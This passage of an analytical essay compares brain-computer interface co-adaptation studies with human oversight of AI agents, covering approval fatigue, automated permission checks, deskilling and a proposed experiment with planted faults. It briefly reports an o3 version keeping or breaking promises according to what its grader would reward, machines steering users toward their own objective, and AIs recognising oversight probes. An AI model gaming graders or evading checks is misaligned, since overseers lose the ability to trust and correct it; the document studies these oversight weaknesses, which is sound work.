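Fukushima and Puphal also tried blocking conventions. When they stopped agents from playing cards in one high-gap situation, the score fell only slightly more than when they blocked equally common plays at random, because the agents made some of the blocked plays in other situations. Blocking plays in several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking them separately added up to 0.77. If the same happens with people and AI agents, banning the phrase "looks fine" may only lead the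 pair to use "no concerns" instead.

The programmer's team could run a simple version of the literal reading. A colleague who has never used the agent reads 50 approvals, predicts for each whether the full tests ran before the merge, and then checks the server logs. If the colleague predicts 48 test runs and the logs show 15, the words in the record mean something that outsiders can't see, and the wrong predictions show which phrases to ask about.

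This check depends on a readable record. Chirra and colleagues required their agents to keep a ledger of each idea they tried, its results, and why they kept or rejected it. The finished strategy was also ordinary code, which an outsider could read and run without relying on those reasons. An agent that acts directly may leave only its messages, its actions and any reasoning it wrote out. That reasoning can help a reviewer, but it may omit what led to the decision.

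An agent's written reasoning could also become harder to read. The training in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* produced shorthand by combining a reward for success with a penalty for words. A developer who applies the same reward and penalty to an agent's written reasoning might get notes that the agent can use but nobody else can understand. This is an inference from a game about describing pictures, but it is still a good reason for the colleague to check the server logs instead of asking the agent whether it ran the tests.

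## How much adapting people can sustain

The safeguards in the last few sections, such as correcting an agent's wrong guesses and testing samples of its work, take people's time, and so does relearning each new version. The adaptation burden of a changed machine is the time and effort a person spends relearning it, plus the errors they make while doing so. If the burden gets too heavy, people may stop relearning or stop checking.

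### What it takes to keep using an interface

Learning to control an interface can take minutes or months. Volunteers using an adaptive muscle interface improved within five minutes, while the two Cybathlon pilots trained for 16 and 35 sessions. But learning is only part of the burden, and people often give up for more practical reasons.

In laboratory studies, the schedule is one limit on how much adapting people can sustain. *Post-stroke aphasia rehabilitation using an adapted visual P300 brain-computer interface training* describes training for people who had lost speech after a stroke. Twelve people enrolled and five left early. Two left for medical reasons, two felt overwhelmed by the training on top of their usual routine, and one left because driving to the sessions took too much of the relatives' time.

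People who use an interface at home don't have to travel, but they still have to set up the equipment. *Home used, patient self-managed, brain-computer interface* followed 15 people with spinal cord injuries who practised regulating their own brain activity to relieve pain. They all learned to run the system, and only one needed all four training sessions before taking it home. But only seven used it for the full two months. Most of the others stopped because of events such as illness or moving house, but two stopped because putting the equipment on took more than 15 minutes. The participants weren't using the system to control a device, so the study provides little evidence about how hard that is to learn, but many interfaces that record through the scalp need similar preparation.

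People put up with more when they have no good alternative. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes a woman who began using an implanted interface independently at home seven months after surgery. At first she used it only outdoors, where her eye-tracking device worked badly. As her eye movements deteriorated, she relied on the interface more and eventually had it on for 20 to 24 hours a day, mainly to call her caregiver.

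How much people use an interface also depends on who has to be present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports on T15, who chose an implanted interface as his main way of communicating. When a research assistant had to oversee every session, he had two to four sessions a week and averaged 3.7 hours a day. Once his care partners were allowed to set up the system themselves, the average rose to 9.5 hours, and in under two years he used it for more than 3,800 hours. This arrangement moved some of the work to his care partners.

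Recalibration adds a smaller but regular burden. The monkey that fed itself with a robotic arm spent five to ten minutes a day getting its decoder to work. For a person, ten minutes a day would come to about 60 hours a year. Some implants need much less, and *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* reports that one person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis controlled devices for three months without recalibration.

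### People who never gain control

Researchers often quote the share of people who cannot use an interface, but they count it differently. In the study of 168 beginners mentioned earlier, 22 per cent could not control the interface efficiently. *P300-Based Brain-Computer Interface Speller* describes a test, in people's homes, of an interface that picks out letters from the brain's response to them. Two of the ten volunteers never started, because the software could not find a usable pattern in their signals. That share is similar to the 22 per cent, but it counts only people with no control, while the 22 per cent also includes people with poor control.

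*A systematic review of research on augmentative and alternative communication brain-computer interface systems* covered 73 studies involving people with disabilities. Forty-nine didn't report whether anyone had withdrawn or been excluded, and eight excluded people who fell below a performance threshold. If researchers recruit ten people, exclude two for poor control and succeed with the other eight, they can report a success rate of 100 per cent rather than 80. Published results probably make interfaces look easier to use than they are.

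### How hard the work feels

Someone can control an interface well and still find it exhausting. In the muscle experiment, users worked harder under some decoder settings even though their tracking was no worse, so measuring performance alone can miss part of the burden on them.

After 120 people played games with an adapting machine, Chasnov and colleagues asked them to fill in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. On a scale from −10 (very low) to 10 (very high), the median was −5 for mental demand, −4 for frustration and −2 for effort. But a quarter of the people rated their effort at 3 or higher. One person wrote that the task had caused anxiety, while another called it easy.

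Most participants found the task fairly light work, but they did it for only 10 to 14 minutes. The published scores also pool all the experiments, so they don't show whether a machine that steers people is more tiring than one that follows them. Most participants thought they had done well, with a median rating of −6 on a scale where −10 meant perfect. The participants included people whose machine had learned to steer them to a worse outcome, but the pooled scores don't show whether those people noticed.

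### What experience changes in an overseer

Unlike T15, people overseeing an AI can reduce their workload by letting the machine carry on without them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often this happens in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

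Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, stopping it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble, and concludes that people aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

That is plausible. A programmer who knows where an agent goes wrong can safely skip most approvals, and an interruption at least shows that somebody was watching. But the figures could also reflect less checking, because they leave out the mistakes that nobody interrupted.

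In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and some because the user had already got enough help. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about three turns out of every 100. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns needed context or a correction.

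The trend may also partly reflect which users stay. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would separate that initial difference from the effect of experience.

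People were less involved in harder work. Among actions that customers' own agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 per cent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent of those on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Some customers may also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

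### Approving one prompt after another

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users, replacing most requests for permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) defends the change with figures showing that people had approved 97 per cent of those requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

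A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent. Finding out how closely people were reading would require a test with commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers in a purpose-built coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

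The test works like the planted faults suggested earlier. It is good evidence that people can approve a dangerous command without taking it in, but weaker evidence of how often programmers do so at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose and were paid to get through a session, and Anthropic had a product decision to justify.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue or habit, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the people who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. For example, testers who clicked through requests quickly would have reached 50 requests sooner. Even at 17 per cent, a fresh reviewer would have missed most of the dangerous commands.

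Outside the test, about half of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. So a developer that asks for more approvals may reduce oversight, if the extra requests lead people to turn them all off.

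### Skill when the machine is switched off

People who rely on a machine to find problems may get worse at finding them alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths, then used it on some days and not on others.

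The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

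Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI support become less focused without it. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, and Poland suspended its screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have inspected each patient more quickly. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for gastroenterologists, that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking.

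Another result from the study is a reason for caution. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the AI did not make up for a loss of attention or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In the second case, some of the six-point drop would have nothing to do with skill.

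A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
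|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only clear change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. When the AI was taken away, they returned to about their starting point. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

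Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. This is weak evidence that AI makes experts worse, but it is enough to justify occasionally testing overseers without their usual tools.

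### Relearning a system that keeps changing

How often a system changes affects how much of an overseer's work rests on out-of-date knowledge. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose an overseer needs R cases to relearn a changed system, and the system changes every N cases. As long as N is larger than R,

share of judgements based on an outdated understanding = R / N

If R is 200, the share is a fifth when the system changes every 1,000 cases and four-fifths when it changes every 250. If the system changes every 200 cases or fewer, the overseer never catches up.

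To see how this affects errors, suppose that 100 in every 1,000 cases contain a fault, and that the overseer catches 90 per cent of faults with an up-to-date understanding and 60 per cent with an outdated one.

| System changes | Judgements based on an outdated understanding | Faults missed per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 10 |
| Every 1,000 cases | 20% | 16 |
| Every 250 cases | 80% | 34 |
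| Every 200 cases or fewer | 100% | 40 |

Frequent releases are usually meant to improve the system. In this example, the system that changes every 250 cases would have to produce fewer than half as many faults as the one that changes less often (47 per 1,000 instead of 100) for the overseer to miss as few.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the overseer's understanding stays outdated until the 200th case and then suddenly becomes correct. If the overseer instead improves steadily over those 200 cases, the number of missed faults falls to 13 with the slower schedule and 22 with the faster one, so the faster schedule is still worse, but by a smaller margin.

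The size of each change matters as well as the number of changes. If an overseer needs 50 cases to relearn the AI after a small update and 200 after a large one, four small updates require as much relearning as one large update. But the overseer may not notice that a small update has changed anything, and so may not start relearning.

The burden also falls unevenly on people who use the same system. Suppose a developer releases a new model every ten weeks, or 50 working days, and people need to review 200 changes to relearn how it behaves. A programmer who reviews 20 changes a day needs ten days, a fifth of the time between releases. A manager who reviews five a day needs 40 days, so four-fifths of the manager's judgements rest on an outdated understanding. A release schedule that suits full-time users may be far too fast for people who check the system's work occasionally.

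Nobody has measured R for any overseer in the studies described here. A team could estimate it by planting faults after each release and recording how many cases the overseer reviews before the catch rate returns to its earlier level.

### Ways to lighten the load

Releasing new versions less often would give people less to adapt to. In the fixed-decoder experiment, monkeys did better with one decoder than with daily refits, though this is evidence only about motor skill. But delaying a release leaves known faults in place for longer. A developer could instead let each team choose when to switch, within limits, so that a new version doesn't arrive in the middle of a difficult project.

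Release notes that describe changes in a model's behaviour could reduce the number of cases an overseer needs. If the developer had told the programmer that the new model writes worse tests, the programmer could have stopped skimming them on the first day. This is an inference from how the mistake arises. Developers also can't describe changes they haven't noticed. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o without realising how it would behave, so no release note could have warned users.

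Practice cases would help if overseers learn mainly from seeing faults. In the example above, 200 ordinary cases contain about 20 faults. If half the practice cases were faulty, the programmer could see 20 faults in 40 cases before reviewing any real work. Somebody would first have to find the new model's typical faults, and the practice might lead the programmer to expect too many faults in ordinary work. We can only guess how well this would work for people who review AI.

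Rotating reviewers through shorter turns might keep them more alert, but if the figures from Anthropic's testers are a guide, it would at best raise the catch rate from 5 per cent back to 17. Alternating between work with and without AI might preserve skill, but the Polish centres had AI-free days, and the drop in detection appeared on those days. Moving people between systems gives them less experience with each one. A programmer who divides 1,000 reviews equally between two agents sees only 500 from each. If both agents change on the original schedule, the share of reviews based on an outdated understanding rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

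Another option is to ask people for fewer but more important decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though they may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. A programmer can probably judge one plan to change a database more carefully than the 60 commands that carry it out, but something else would then have to check that the commands follow the plan.

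The agent can also help decide when a person is needed. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. These questions save the user from watching every step, but only if the agent recognises when it is unsure, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments.

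### If a better machine needs less checking

A good reply to most of this is that people may not need to carry the burden at all, because human vigilance matters less if the machine makes fewer mistakes or another machine catches them.

The comparison with Anthropic's testers supports this reply. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and did no worse in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

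Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

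Fewer mistakes can also outweigh poorer oversight. Suppose a new agent makes ten faults per 1,000 cases instead of 100. The programmer would then need 2,000 cases to see 20 faults, and if the agent changes every 1,000 cases, the programmer may never learn where it goes wrong. But even if the programmer's understanding is always outdated and they miss 40 per cent of faults, they would miss only four per 1,000 cases, compared with 16 before.

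The improvement disappears if the remaining faults are more than four times as harmful on average. That could happen if the agent gets better at routine work and people then trust it with riskier tasks. A misnamed variable and a deleted customer database each count as one fault, so a falling fault rate doesn't by itself justify less checking.

Automating one check can also leave people with more of another to do. Anthropic's automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It doesn't judge whether the code does what the programmer wanted. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted it, users with the check submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review. These users may have been more productive anyway. But if the check is responsible for the increase, a programmer who used to review 20 changes a day now has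 25 to review, and fewer interruptions in which to learn how the agent works.

The reply is weakest when the automated check returns control to a person. After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mistakes are most likely or most harmful in these cases, and the person who takes over may not have read a permission request closely for weeks. A team that relies on an automated check could give its reviewers a few planted requests each week, so that they practice on dangerous commands before they see a real one.

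## Does the comparison with AI oversight hold?

Applying cursor research to AI oversight assumes that the two loops are alike in the ways that matter. They share some important features. Both have two learners, each learner knows the other only in part, and the machine's actions change the data it later learns from. Some results depend only on these features. For example, two learners who respond to the same error can overcorrect, whether the signal comes from a muscle or a code review. Rabadi treats brain-computer interfaces and search engines as one mathematical problem because searchers and search engines also learn to work together.

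People in industry have begun to draw the comparison too. In an article about the University of Washington's muscle experiment, the telecoms company Orange asked François Bourquin, one of its AI specialists, what the experiment means for supervising AI. Bourquin sees programmers who barely have time to read the code that AI writes for them, and concludes, "It's the machine that waits, period." This is an opinion based on experience, and the experiment did not test it.

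Other results depend on features of a cursor task that AI oversight may lack. A lesson from the laboratory should carry over only if the features that produced it are also present in overseers and AI systems.

### When the overseer does not know the answer

T5 could correct the cursor when it went off course because he knew which button he wanted. But a programmer may approve an AI's faulty code change because it looks right, and training the AI on that approval reinforces the fault.

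In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get better judgements when neither people nor machines are fully reliable. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. An AI checker that could search the web was right 87.7 per cent of the time. People working alone were right 75.1 per cent of the time, or 80.6 per cent when the researchers took the majority answer.

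The researchers then ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. When confidence was above 62 per cent, they accepted the checker's verdict. Otherwise they used the people's majority answer. People decided 280 sentences this way and were right on 71.3 per cent of them, compared with 60.5 per cent for the checker. Combined accuracy was 89.3 per cent, and it rose to 91.3 per cent when people could see the web pages and quotations the checker had found. Also showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the checker was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

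Later attempts on other tasks have gone less well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of combination on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. It raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

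Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement but no reliable way to use it. Their 3,957 items included unsafe plans by AI agents and examples of deceptive behaviour. The AI was right on 65.3 per cent of them, and groups of three people were right on a further 12.7 per cent that the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would therefore score

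65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent

But the methods they tested for choosing between the two did slightly worse, on average, than simply using whichever source was better.

The case for a machine that follows the person weakens most when the overseer doesn't know the right answer. Inferring a cursor target works because the user eventually reaches it, but such an overseer has no equivalent way to correct the machine. It also becomes more urgent to ask whose goal the person and machine serve once they have adapted to each other, since they can settle on a wrong answer.

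The finding that people improve with practice still holds. In a later round of the fact-checking study, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, though some of this may reflect which raters stayed in the pool. But the checker's evidence no longer helped these more practised raters, and showing them everything, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. This complicates the case for keeping the machine fixed, because a fixed decoder becomes more useful as its user learns, whereas a fixed form of AI help can become less useful.

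### When the consequences arrive late

A person using a brain-computer interface sees the cursor move within a fraction of a second, but a programmer who approves an AI agent's flawed database design may see no trouble for six months. By then, the programmer may have approved hundreds of other changes, and the agent's developer may have released a new model.

In the one-signal model with λ = 0.5, a delay of one update halved the highest stable learning rate. Longer delays lower it further. Suppose a learner removes a share k of the error it sees at each update, but the error it sees is d updates old. A disturbance then follows

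x_new = x − k × (x from d updates ago)

and dies out only if

k < 2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

With no delay, the error eventually settles as long as each correction is less than twice the reported error. With monthly updates and a six-month delay, the limit drops to about 0.24 times the reported error. A developer that corrected half of each reported error would then produce growing swings, because it would keep responding to complaints about a model it had already changed several times. It could correct errors faster if it kept track of corrections that hadn't yet shown up in the complaints.

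The lesson about pacing therefore matters more, at least for gradual adjustments. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault should still fix it or restore the old version at once.

Late feedback also weakens part of the case for keeping the machine fixed. Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys learned their decoder because they saw the result of every attempt. Overseers who keep an AI model unchanged for ten weeks learn nothing in that time about faults that take six months to appear. Reviewers can get quick feedback from planted faults, but only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

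Organisations can also have someone other than the reviewer watch for slow consequences. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns across many outputs over days or weeks, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. This catches slow problems that an individual reviewer would miss. But the reviewer who approved the database design may never hear that it failed, and may then approve the next one like it.

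### When the machine can model the person

The decoder in the muscle experiment had 128 weights, none of which described its user, but a frontier AI model can represent the person or process that judges it. The late version of o3, for example, kept or broke a promise depending largely on what it predicted its grader would reward.

A machine can steer a person without having a model of them. In the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, a machine that adjusted a single number moved people to the outcome that met its own objective. But it had to try different rules on each person and measure the results, while a machine that can predict its overseer may not need those trials. The risk that a person and a machine settle into a stable pattern that serves the wrong goal is therefore more urgent for AI. Random probes also become less reliable if the AI can recognise them, though a team can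 still test its reviewers by planting faults after the AI has finished its work.

The advice to make small updates weakens for a different reason. A typical cursor decoder is linear, so blending two decoders blends their effects in the same proportions. That isn't guaranteed for a large neural network, where a small change to the weights may leave most behaviour alone and sharply alter the rest. The developer would have to measure the size of an update by how much it changes the model's behaviour, for instance by running the old and new versions on 1,000 stored tasks and counting how often their decisions differ.

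Interfaces are becoming more like the AI systems in this comparison. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* describes an interface with an AI copilot that interprets what its user is trying to do. The copilot improved one paralysed participant's performance almost fourfold and let the participant move coloured blocks with a robotic arm, which the participant could not do without it. With such a copilot, a good score no longer shows how much of the control is the user's. Nagarajan suggests withdrawing the AI's help in a controlled way and measuring what the user can still do. The same test would suit an overseer who uses AI assistance.

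### One model and many overseers

T5's decoder learned from T5 and served only him. A commercial AI model learns from many people, and most of the people who later rely on it had no part in its training.

Some private habits are less likely to form when many people use the same model. If a programmer and an agent share no stored notes, a model that a million others also use has little chance to learn that this programmer's "looks fine" means "skip the tests". But a developer's raters may all share a habit, such as rewarding confident answers, and the model can learn it from all of them. Replacing one rater would reveal the habit only if the new rater came from outside the group, since everyone in the group shares it.

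Having many overseers also helps less than one might expect. If five people were each right 75 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority answer would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues were individually about that accurate and gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, but their majority was right only 80.6 per cent of the time, presumably because many of them found the same sentences difficult.

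AI assistance can make people's mistakes still more alike. On items the AI had got wrong, Shi and colleagues found that unaided groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while groups that had seen three possible answers from the same AI model were right 20.6 per cent of the time. Across all those items, potential corrections fell from about 500 to about 280. The assisted groups did slightly better on everything else, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and a team that tracked only that measure would have missed the drop. The researchers describe this as a comparison of conditions, not proof that the assistance caused the drop.

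If it did cause the drop, the lesson about drifting standards is more urgent with many overseers than with one, because a thousand reviewers who adapt to the same model may stop noticing the same faults, while a person who adapts to a decoder affects only one cursor.

Having many users does give AI developers one advantage. So few people have implanted interfaces that researchers often have to compare the same person on different days. An AI developer could give an update to a random half of its customers and compare them with the other half.

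### When people can reason and make rules

A person learning a new decoder mostly has to practise, because nobody can explain how to fire a particular set of neurons. An overseer can read about a model's weaknesses, ask a colleague, or decide that two people must approve any change to the payment system. Decoder users can sometimes do more than practise, as when the older Cybathlon pilot improved his results by suggesting better game controls. But overseers rely less on practice, so they may relearn a changed machine much faster than the motor experiments suggest, which weakens the case against frequent updates.

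However, people using the fact-checking interface relied too much on the AI's information when they saw its reasoning and verdict, despite warnings in several places that the information could mislead them.

A rule can help when a person's attention fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action when an agent takes a long sequence of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, and fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. This resembles the staged schedule for decoders, in which changes become rarer as the person and decoder improve together. The interface studies help expose a gap in this approach. The evidence of reliability comes from one version of the agent working with one set of reviewers, so if the developer replaces the agent,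 it would be sensible to bring back some approvals until the new version has its own record.

Whether rules work also depends on the people who apply them. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues say that effective oversight depends on access to the relevant information, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and suitable intentions. A cursor task provides nearly all of these by design, since the user can see the cursor, can move it, and wants it on the target. A code reviewer may have too little time to read the code, no authority to delay a release, and a bonus that depends on how much gets shipped, which are problems that no choice of update speed would fix.

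### How little direct evidence there is

The strongest objection to the comparison may be that hardly anyone has tested it. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only eleven observed more than one episode. A pair cannot drift, settle or build up a private habit in a single episode, so most of the studies could not have detected these effects. The review aimed to cover the range of mechanisms rather than the whole literature, so its counts are only a rough guide to the field. Even the seven works in which both sides adapted are a mixed group. They include a theory of how AI and whole populations shape each other, and a system in which people and a model taught each other to classify messages. The second is perhaps the closest to oversight.

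*Co-Alignment* proposes a method for mutual adaptation, in which both sides learn, but it uses a neural network in place of the person. Evidence from real use is also scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols extend limited human judgement to more capable AI. The paper also reports no known literature on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

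### An experiment on overseers

Moghaddam and Alipour say that a proper test of mutual adaptation would need to have the same partners meet repeatedly, compare their joint performance each time with that of the better partner working alone, and record how reliance changes. The Dagstuhl group adds measures such as mental load, time taken, and performance with and without oversight. Part of the equipment could be the open-source platform that Bansal and colleagues released for studying how people learn an AI's weaknesses and adapt to its updates. The design below combines these ideas with those from the interface studies. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are illustrative.

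Suppose 180 programmers each review 100 changes a week from a coding agent for twelve weeks, with 60 assigned at random to each of three groups. The first group uses agents that are not retrained. In the second, each programmer's agent is retrained every four weeks on that programmer's approvals and corrections. In the third, this retraining happens every week.

The researchers plant an error in one change in 20 after the agent has finished, and remove it after the review. Half of these errors resemble the agent's usual mistakes and half don't. A reviewer who has learned the agent's habits should catch more of the first kind and perhaps fewer of the second. The researchers keep all planted errors out of the agent's training, because otherwise it would learn from mistakes it hadn't made.

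In week seven, everyone works with the agent of someone else in their group, then returns to their own. Each agent has adapted to its usual partner, except in the first group, where the agents are frozen and identical. The first group therefore shows how much people change their behaviour merely because they have been told about a swap.

The programmers take a test before the first week and again after the last, looking for faults in unfamiliar code without AI explanations or tools. Comparing their results with those of another group that reviews code without AI throughout would show how much of any change comes from practice.

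The main result would be the number of faults reviewers miss rather than the number they catch, because a better agent makes fewer faults to catch. To estimate it, the researchers would have experts count the agent's own faults in a random sample of changes, then multiply that count by the share of planted faults that reviewers miss. They would also count the sound changes that reviewers reject, because a reviewer could avoid missing any faults by rejecting every change.

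| View | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine fixed | Reviewers of the frozen agent catch more faults each month, and the fewest get through | Their catch rate stays flat, or more faults get through than in both other groups |
| Let the machine follow the person | With weekly updates, the fewest faults get through and new partners do well | Approvals rise while correct work doesn't, or results collapse after the swap |
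| Adapt at a planned pace | With monthly updates, the fewest faults get through, and catch rates recover before the next update | The frozen or the weekly agent does as well or better |

A clear drop in one group's performance on the final test, compared with the programmers who had no AI, would count against that group's schedule, even if its earlier results were good.

Each reviewer would see about 20 planted faults in the last four weeks. If reviewers' true catch rates varied by about 15 percentage points around an average of 70 per cent, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points between two groups, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

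Some results would count against the comparison. If reviewers caught the same share of faults at every update speed, the lessons about pacing would probably not apply to overseers. If a page of release notes removed any differences in that share, the reviewers' difficulty in adapting would be mostly a lack of information, unlike the slow learning that a new decoder requires. The researchers could test the effect of the notes by giving them to a random half of each updated group.

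Even a clear result would leave open the hardest case, where nobody knows the right answer. The researchers know where they planted the faults, just as Chase and colleagues knew where the target was. Twelve weeks is also too short for many consequences to appear. The researchers could follow the approved changes for another year and include some cases on which experts disagree. For those cases, they could measure whether reviewers' answers moved towards the agent's, but not whether the answers were right.
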